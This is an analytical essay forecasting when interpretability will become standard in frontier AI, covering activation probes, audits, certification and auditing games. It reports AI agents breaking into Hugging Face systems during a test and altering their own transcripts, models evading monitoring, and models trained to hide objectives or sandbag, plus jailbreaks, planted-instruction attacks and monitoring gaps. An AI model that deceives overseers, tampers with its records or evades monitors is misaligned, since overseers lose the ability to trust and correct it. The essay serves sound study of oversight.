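# When interpretability could become standard in frontier AI systems: forecasting to the mid-2030s

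## What "embedded" and "standard" would mean

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, rather than of the text and actions it produces. Researchers take the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer and try to work out what they represent, how they lead to the answer, and what would happen with a different input. Some of this work is already used in products, while much of the rest is still research. Google, for example, runs small detectors on the internal computations of Gemini, its main language model, to catch people who want help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

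Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether interpretability becomes a standard part of them by the end of 2035 depends partly on science, money and law, but also a good deal on what "embedded" and "standard" mean. Some definitions are nearly met already, while others require something nobody yet knows how to do.

### What the methods look at

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers, and passes the numbers through a stack of layers until the last layer yields the next token. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains this process plainly. The numbers in between are called activations, and each token has a long list of them at every layer. The developer can get them without extra computation because the model computes them anyway, but nobody can tell what a list means by looking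 at it.

An activation probe is the simplest example. A researcher collects texts that have some property, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and texts that lack it, records the model's activations on both sets, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then scores new text, and the developer can intervene when the score passes a threshold. Someone has to choose the property beforehand, which limits what a probe can find. A simple probe also detects a correlation, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), so the score may track some other difference between the two sets that the researcher never thought of.

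A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to supply a list of properties. They train a second network to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, then try to name the features. They do this because a single neuron seldom represents a single idea. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so watching neuron 1 alone would reveal very little. Hopes for this approach were high in 2023 but fell over the next two years. Different teams found different sets of features in the same model, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

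Circuit analysis tries to find the mechanism behind a behaviour, meaning the parts of the network that together produce it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the guess, for example by altering one part and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted. The mechanisms they find can be strange. A small model that learned modular addition (adding hours on a clock face) did it with a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, where a person would simply carry. Researchers worked this out only after the model had learned it, and the model was far simpler than a frontier system.

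These are all white-box methods, meaning they need access to the model's internals. Behavioural tests are black-box because the tester only supplies inputs and studies the outputs. Most safety work so far has relied on behavioural tests. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of a version of GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the fault in the model's behaviour and fixed it through further training and a better system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to a circuit. Potts, who works on interpretability, would still rely on adversarial behavioural testing for his main risk assessments in the near term. He would also invest in studying models' internals because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

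Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is an output because it is text, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) refers to it as a model's "internal reasoning". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, classifies it as external behaviour in *Why we're working on white box control*, and warns that the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts it in a separate "gray-box" category.

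### Who does the work and what depends on it

Real-time monitoring is the developer's job, and software does nearly all of it while the model runs. The decision whether to let a response or an action go ahead has to be made quickly. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review.

An audit is slower, and people carry it out. As Brundage and colleagues use the term, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets the relevant standards. This takes at least weeks and can take years. A release decision may depend on the result, as may the trust of people who have no other way to see inside the company. Researchers differ somewhat on whether an audit has to examine the model's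 internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system whatever its inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need more, because weights and activations let them mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly. These positions are compatible, since black-box access could be necessary without being sufficient.

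In certification, a recognised body formally states that a system meets a published standard. Most of the buyers, insurers and regulators who rely on that statement never see the evidence, so its value depends almost entirely on what the standard requires the certifier to examine.

Monitoring, audits and certification need separate forecasts because a method can be ready for one and not for another. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception beat every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. *Telling FIBS* also argues that ambitious audits before release must wait for a better understanding of the personas a language model can take on.

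### Weak and strong embedding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, "or to accomplish other practical goals", so their definition covers a very wide range of abilities.

A probe that flags harmful requests is a weak form of embedding, because it can be useful even if nobody knows why the model would have complied or refused. The strong form is a verified explanation of why a model acts as it does. Researchers identify the mechanism and derive predictions about inputs they did not use to find it, and other people confirm those predictions. Many uses fall between these two. For example, an auditor might get a lead from a sparse autoencoder and confirm it by ordinary testing, which uses the model's internals but explains little about its behavior.

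*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, places the methods along this range. Developers are starting to use simple probes in production, while more advanced white-box techniques are used experimentally in audits and are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. Two forecasters could agree with this assessment and still give dates many years apart because one is forecasting the weak form and the other the strong form.

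"Standard" is slippery too. It can mean that most leading developers do a thing, or that a published norm requires it, and either can be true without the other. The vocabulary has not settled: NIST (2026), the American standards agency, described common terminology for monitoring AI systems after deployment as nascent. (Even "embedded" has a rival use. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply it to independent evaluators who work inside a developer's offices and systems.)

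The forecast probably depends more on whether chain-of-thought monitoring counts as interpretability than on any other choice of definition. Language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). If that counts as interpretability, real-time monitoring is already close to standard, but it may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile. UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models have since shown that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September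 2026, is better at avoiding monitoring. If models switched to latent reasoning, in which they reason in their internal state without writing anything down, there would be no chain of thought to read. The experts in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagree about whether that switch is coming.

The effect on audits is similar, since even the lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe include access to chain-of-thought text. It matters less for certification, because a company's procedures can be certified without anyone examining a model.

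The criteria below exclude chain of thought because the model itself produces that text, and an agent with the right access can tamper with the record of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry's blog post about the investigations, *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), reports that the evaluation group METR found the agents researching ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. Henry also searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words. OpenAI maintains that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but it would be a success for monitoring that doesn't examine the model's computations.

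### Criteria for 31 December 2035

A forecast must be settled by observable facts, so it first has to specify which developers it covers. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has proposed a disclosure scheme for general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Brundage and colleagues allow a one-year lag in their definition of frontier AI. The longer lag seems better here because it keeps a company on the list between releases. This forecast therefore covers the five companies with the most capable publicly available general-purpose models on 31 December 2035, measured on a broad suite of benchmarks, excluding any company more than a year behind the best. A practice is standard if at least four of the five meet the criterion, or all of them if fewer than five qualify.

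| | Real-time monitoring | Audits | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 90% of customers' requests to the developer's most capable public model, on services it runs, October to December 2035 | Three-quarters of the new flagship models it released in 2034 and 2035 | Its most capable public model, in the version in service on 31 December 2035 |
| What has to happen | A check on activations runs in time to stop or limit harm, and a flag triggers an action or a further check that can do so | Before release, auditors use activations or weights to test a stated safety claim; outsiders do this work, or repeat part of it | A recognised body certifies the model against a published standard |
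| Public evidence | The developer's own statement of method, coverage and response, unless an outside review contradicts it | A report that names the outsiders, the methods and the main findings | The certifier's public register and the text of the standard |
| Voluntary or required | Voluntary practice counts | Voluntary practice counts | A voluntary certificate counts, but the standard must require an examination of internals |

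The threshold of four out of five developers is a judgement call. One holdout should not prevent a practice from counting as standard, but two would suggest a divided industry. Developers that do not disclose whether they meet a criterion are counted as failing it, so a secretive developer can fail a criterion that it meets in private.

None of the criteria requires the strong form. Anyone who wants to forecast it can add the condition that outsiders have confirmed that the explanation correctly predicts what the model does on inputs not used to build it. The audit criterion corresponds roughly to the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, where auditors use model internals to investigate problems such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). Their third level, which they consider not yet feasible, includes full white-box access and comprehensive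 interpretability research.

The monitoring criterion is lenient about evidence because outsiders can rarely measure traffic, so it could pass a developer that falls short. monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to test whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, with good reason. About 10% of the traffic that OpenAI should have been monitoring on Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026, according to an outside review summarised in Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). A gap of that size in customer traffic would put a developer right at the 90% threshold.

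The criterion leaves out a developer's internal use because the public can see even less of that traffic than of customers' requests, and a narrow criterion is better than one where nobody can tell whether it has been met. The exclusion is still a real loss, since the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic at OpenAI skip the activation probes and go straight to review by another model.

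### Hard cases

A probe that runs on every request does not count if the developer only stores its scores, because monitoring exists to stop or limit harm and a log does neither. A probe whose flag only prompts another check can count, provided that a later step can act in time. OpenAI's arrangement has this structure, in which a flag sends the activity to a reviewing model and anything suspicious then goes to an investigating agent. However, Diario TI notes that outside frontier training OpenAI's alerts reach the responsible staff only during working hours, and that the company has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. A flag raised late on Friday that waits for someone to arrive on Monday would not count unless an automatic safeguard had acted first.

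The criterion also sets no minimum accuracy, which is uncomfortable because a poor alarm could count as "standard" in 2035. Even a detector that scores well can be a poor alarm. One common score, the AUC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one, so a perfect detector scores 1. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a score of .998 did not guarantee that the detector was identifying malicious content, and in which a monitor scoring .94 could make agents less successful once it was allowed to intervene. But an accuracy threshold chosen now would probably be outdated by 2035, and people can at least observe adoption.

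An internal audit that no outsider has checked fails the audit criterion, even though its scope might be wide and insiders may see more than any visitor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists dangerous capabilities, access controls, logging, incident response and release gates among the things such a team could examine. But the public cannot tell whether the team studied the model's internals or its paperwork, and outsiders do find things that insiders miss. In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. Diario TI reports that he found that changing one environment variable (a software setting) greatly reduced the chance that the system would monitor a given piece of traffic. An audit passes if the developer's own researchers do the interpretability work and an independent group reruns a sample of it.

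The remaining case is a certificate for a management system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations develop, deploy and oversee AI. Dynascale, a technology group in Douglas, gained certification after an independent audit, as Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports. A Romanian software company was also certified, and Romania Insider's *ASSIST Software Clears One of the World's Newest AI Audits* lists the requirements as defined oversight responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, traceable outputs, and documented monitoring after deployment. A company could do all of this without anyone examining the model's activations, so the certification criterion would still resolve to no even if all five covered developers held the certificate on the closing date. To change that,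 a standards body would have to add a clause requiring the certifier to examine the model itself. The certificate would also have to cover the version in service, which is hard when developers replace their models so often.

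## Experiments on real-time monitors that read a model's activations

Researchers have tested activation probes much more thoroughly for detecting misuse than for detecting a model's own bad conduct. Misuse means a person trying to get dangerous help from the model, for example with a cyberattack or a weapon. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a detailed study of misuse probes for their own frontier models. Smaller studies have since examined how changes to a model affect its probes and whether probes can predict what an AI agent is about to do.

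### Training and running a probe

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on only 3,175 labelled texts, using the activations from one layer about halfway up the model. Let $x_j$ be the list of activations for token $j$ at that layer. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the list, and its score for a text $S$ of $n$ tokens is

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

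The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and averages over the tokens. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ until $\sigma(f(S)+b)$ is close to 1 for harmful texts and close to 0 for harmless ones, where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training does not change the language model.

The probe raises a flag when $\sigma(f(S)+b) > \tau$. The developer chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a lower one catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. These weights are partly a business judgement. Almost all traffic is harmless, so Google would rather miss some attacks than keep interrupting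 people who want help with their code.

A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed, whereas a separate language model has to process the whole text again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so a probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

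### Google's problem with long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, someone who asks how hackers got into Equifax in 2017 is probably a student or a security engineer. The test texts therefore included harmless security questions that resembled harmful ones. They also deliberately differed from the training texts, since real users will send kinds of prompts that the developer didn't collect.

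The probes missed most attacks hidden in very long prompts. Some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them ordinary code, with a short harmful request somewhere among them. The linear probe missed 99.13% of these attacks because the formula above averages over every token, which gives a 100-token request only about one nine-thousandth of the weight. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.88%.

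Using the highest-scoring token instead of the average avoids this problem but causes false alarms, because among 900,000 harmless tokens, a few will score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also raised a false alarm on 82% of the harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two methods by taking a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and then using the highest of those averages. Neighbouring tokens dilute a chance spike in one token, while a real request lasts long enough to keep the average high. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of the harmless long prompts.

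Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The new designs did nearly as well after training on short texts alone.

The table gives some of the results. The language models in it worked as classifiers, receiving the text along with an instruction to judge it.

| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, multi-turn conversations | Missed, attacks that Gemini had disguised |
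|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 33.87% |
| Probe from automated search | 2.53% | 0.1% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 27.61% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 41.76% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |

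Kramár and colleagues write at one point that their probes perform better than language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The cost claim seems solid, but "better" doesn't match their table, where Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than the selected probe. The claim may come from an earlier draft that gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With a weight of 1, the selected probe has a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The ranking therefore depends on how much a missed attack matters, and the error bars are wide. A fair reading is that the probes perform about as well as the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost, which is still impressive.

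### Letting the probe decide which cases need a closer look

A cascade is a monitor in stages, where a cheap check decides which cases a costlier one examines. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f(S) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f(S) < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f(S) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

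The probe classifies the clear cases, which have the highest and lowest probe scores, and the language model classifies the uncertain ones in between. To set the thresholds, the researchers started from a hypothetical setup in which the language model classified everything. They then reassigned cases to the probe from the top and bottom of the score range, always choosing those that added the least error. Sometimes this reduced the error, because the probe was right on cases the language model got wrong.

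The best setting sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, though here too the error bars overlap. (An appendix gives about 3% for what looks like the same setting.) One cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Past the best setting, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It started with a simple attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and cut the test error roughly in half. It also rediscovered the technique of using the highest-scoring token. The resulting probe was no better than the selected probe, which people had designed. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the selected probe did better 51% of the time.

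This still helps anyone who has to build a new probe for every new model, but the search needs close supervision. Part of its early progress came from lucky random starting values. In a related search for test attacks, some early runs scored high by crashing the servers, because the scoring rule counted a missing answer as a success.

Two limits of the Gemini study matter for a forecast. It covers only what users send, so it doesn't show whether a probe can detect halfway through a response that the model has begun to give dangerous help. Kramár and colleagues also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which people study the defence and adjust to it, and they cite an argument that preventing such attacks entirely may be impossible. The attacks in the last column of the table are a mild version of this problem, since a language model produced them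 in a single round of rewriting.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's probe checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in particular for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one language model to check inputs and another to check outputs. That system increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. Because it checked inputs and outputs separately, it was also vulnerable to attackers who arranged an exchange so that neither looked harmful without the other.

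Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with a single classifier that sees the response together with the prompt. This cut the rate at which hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities by more than half, but took 50% more compute to run. They then put a smaller language model in front of the classifier and passed on only the traffic it flagged, about 10% of the total. This greatly reduced compute, but the small model still had to process everything and accounted for about 77% of the compute that remained, so it was the natural part to replace with a probe.

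The probe built by Cunningham and colleagues uses every layer and scores the response while the model is still writing it. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but even a harmful exchange usually starts with harmless words. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards flagging harmless openings. To avoid this, they averaged the score over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. Training then doesn't penalize the probe for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but it does penalize confident false alarms heavily. On a set of about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the success rate against this probe was about 1.4%, close to that of a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

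In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores as $0.55 \times z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \times z_{\text{classifier}}$, because the two make different mistakes. A probe paired with a language model did better than a pair of language models.

| | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
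| Target | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| What the probe covers | The user's input | The input and the response, during generation |
| Activations | One middle layer | All layers |
| Cases the probe passes on | About 8% | About 5.5% |
| Who decides those cases | A language model | A weighted mix of probe and language model |
| False alarms or refusals | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts (probe alone) | 0.05% of real traffic (whole system) |

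The final system has 3.5% of the old one's overhead. Anthropic estimates that it would use about 1% more compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic. That is consistent with the old system's overhead of 23.7%, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But in their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for the older design and 0.036% for the cascade of two language models. By those figures, the system with the probe refused about a third less often than the older design, but slightly more often than the cascade without the probe. All these rates are acceptably low, so the case for the probe rests mainly on its lower cost.

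Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a single method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions). The older design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would have produced about four in 198,000, but these numbers are too small for a firm comparison. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, though everyone who wrote it works at Anthropic.

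Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Google's results on this are mixed. The selected Gemini probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash, but it missed about twice as many of the disguised attacks as Flash did.

### Why one stage isn't enough

Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a probe with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a hypothetical developer handles 100 million exchanges a day, and 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 in total, is harmful. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

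A second stage that keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave 855 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half would be real. It would examine only about 0.1% of the day's traffic, and the two stages together would miss 145 harmful exchanges. If a person needed five minutes to review an alarm, reviewing all of the probe's alarms would take about 1,050 people working eight hours a day, while reviewing those left after the second stage would take about 20.

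The 1% is the demanding assumption, because the only harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are those the probe wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be the confusing ones. If both stages made the same mistakes, the second would remove very few false alarms, so it is very important that Anthropic's probe and its language-model classifier tend to make mistakes on different exchanges.

At Anthropic's actual rates, the same traffic would send 5.5 million exchanges a day to the classifier and lead to 50,000 refusals. If only 1,000 exchanges were harmful, at least 49,000 of those refusals would be mistakes. A developer might accept that, because users who are wrongly refused can rephrase the question or give up, but it could hardly close 50,000 accounts a day on the same evidence.

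The rarer harmful exchanges are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If 1 exchange in 10 million were harmful, the same two stages would leave 8 or 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

### Keeping a probe working

A probe is fitted to one model's activations, but developers often change their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new versions.

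Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes fewer resources to run, lowered the AUC (the ranking score from the previous section) by 0.05 or more in only about 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further for some purpose, caused drops that large in 43% to 54% of cases. It left 13.75% of the probes with an AUC below 0.70, Duan's threshold for calling a probe unusable. Probes for personal information were affected most.

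The information was usually still in the updated model's activations, but it was encoded differently. A probe that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Duan also tested an easier repair that needed no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new versions and fitted a map from the new activations to approximations of the old ones, so that the old probe could still be used. This repaired all 111 stale cases in the test. The standard was lenient, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original scores. Duan could also predict fairly well which probes would fail, so a developer would know which to check first.

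These were light updates to small models. A new flagship may differ from its predecessor in size and design, in which case the developer will probably have to train a new probe. That looks manageable too, since most of the labelled texts can be reused. Cunningham and colleagues did their probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and built the final system for Sonnet 4.5. The greater danger is probably that nobody checks whether an old probe still works, since it will keep producing scores even after it fails, and the failure can't be detected from the scores alone.

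Hardware adds a smaller complication. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the numerical format and on how many requests they process together, so the same text can yield slightly different activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect with 768 probes on three small open models. Between setups, 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed when they scored the prompt, compared with 2.8% when they scored text the model had generated.

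The rounding affected verdicts mostly indirectly, by occasionally making the model choose a different word, after which the two responses diverged. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the responses had diverged, compared with less than 0.2% where the words were identical. This should matter little to a developer, since a different response deserves its own verdict, but an outsider trying to reproduce a flag would need the exact text. Khatri's probes detected sentiment and spam, so the percentages may not carry over to safety monitors.

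### When the model's own conduct is the concern

An AI agent leaves a visible record of what it has read and done. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* argues that an ideal observer with the full text would gain nothing from the agent's activations, because the text and the model's fixed weights determine them entirely. Real observers are far from ideal, so activations could still help in practice.

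*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that combining text and activations improved on a text classifier in two of four settings. With the threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, the text classifier caught 38% of high-stakes requests and the combination caught 64%. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the figures were 61% and 72%.

In the other two settings, which involved agents, reading activations brought no clear improvement. In one, an agent encountered instructions that an attacker had planted in its material, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. At the 5% setting, the main activation probe caught 2 of 38 cases, and a monitor that saw only the text also caught 2. Another probe caught none of the 38 despite an AUC of 0.92. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced nearly 20%.

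In the remaining setting, where agents worked through a web browser, the experiment had only 23 harmless examples, too few to set a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate will stay under 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples, since 59 is the smallest $m$ for which $0.95^m \le 0.05$.

False alarms also add up when a monitor checks an agent many times during a task. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 5% per check, the chance is 40% after ten checks. Even the 0.1% rate in the example above would cause a false alarm in about 39% of harmless tasks with 500 checks each. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a developer has to measure false alarms per task to find out.

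This is weak evidence against probes for agents. Both agent experiments used a single model with 7 billion parameters, and the text-only monitor in the planted-instructions test had help from a model twice that size, so a probe that matches it with less compute could still be useful. The sabotage and deception probes in *Telling FIBS* were more encouraging. The planted-instructions test also provides little evidence about a model's own unwanted aims, because the bad aim in that test came from an outsider.

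Monitors for aims that nobody gave the model are harder to test than monitors for harmful requests. For harmful requests, a developer can hire people to attack a model and ask experts to label thousands of examples. Confirmed cases of a frontier model pursuing an aim that nobody gave it are much scarcer, even after the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers mostly have to instruct or train a model to misbehave, and a probe trained on the results may learn to detect signs that the misbehavior was staged. If real cases are also very rare, the false-alarm problem is most severe here, because even a low error rate could produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

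Misuse probes are ready now. They use very little compute, they perform about as well as classifiers that use much more when a language model backs them up, and developers seem able to maintain them. A misuse probe is enough to meet the monitoring criterion for 2035, so the technical obstacles look small. When the criterion is met depends mostly on whether developers choose to run probes on nearly all their traffic and say so publicly. The forecast for reliably detecting a model's own unwanted aims should be much later and much less certain. Good results on frontier agents, over long tasks and with a false-alarm limit fixed in advance, would be a reason to make that forecast earlier.

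## Experiments on audits that look inside a model

The shortage of real cases affects audits as well as monitors. Researchers therefore measure how often an audit finds a hidden fault by making models with known faults, which they call model organisms. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Comparing auditors who can see the model's internals with auditors who can't gives an idea of how much that access helps.

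### Two games with human auditors

Researchers at Anthropic set the pattern in 2025 with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper on reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The fictitious paper listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Four teams of auditors had to find the common cause, which was that the model did whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded.

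Success at auditing this model has depended heavily on access to its training data, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Someone who can search the data can come across the invented documents, but an outside auditor may have no right to see them. The game also gave auditors little reason to avoid false alarms, because the team that planted the fault didn't build models that looked faulty but weren't.

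*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game led by UK AISI. A red team prepared five models, of which two (Cedar and Oak) sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have, and three (Baobab, Maple and Yew) did not. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. The team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could read activations but not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could train them. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each of the other models, with evidence that a referee could follow.

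The blue team lost both phases. In the first, it classified one of the five models correctly. It rated all three innocent models more than 90% likely to be guilty and was confident that only Cedar, which was guilty, was fit for deployment. In the second, it classified two correctly, Cedar as guilty and Maple as innocent, but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak.

The researchers judged ten detection methods. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when everyone knew the answers, so those results are weaker evidence.

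| Method | What the auditors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Read the models' answers for mistakes that looked deliberate | Nothing suspicious on Cedar, weak signs on Oak, many false alarms |
| Prompting | Varied the instructions and looked for jumps in score | Innocent models often improved as much as sandbaggers |
| User persona attacks | Had the model write the user's side of a conversation | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than innocent models |
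| Deception probes | Scored activations for dishonesty | Clear signal on Cedar, nothing useful on Oak, some false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | Scored activations for deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing* | Added random noise to the weights and looked for higher scores | Small, inconsistent gains, including in models that weren't sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Looked for suspicious features | Some promising features, but an ordinary model had a suspicious one too |
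| Training on the same test | Trained the model on one correct worked example | Brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but some innocent models improved too |
| Training on a different test | Looked for gains that carried over | Worked on Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, and failed on Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Trained the model to stop refusing requests | No gains, and most scores fell |

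The blue team raised false alarms about Yew, which was in effect a copy of the small model the team was using as its harmless reference, padded to look larger. The team expected more from a larger model, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes as a sign of deceit.

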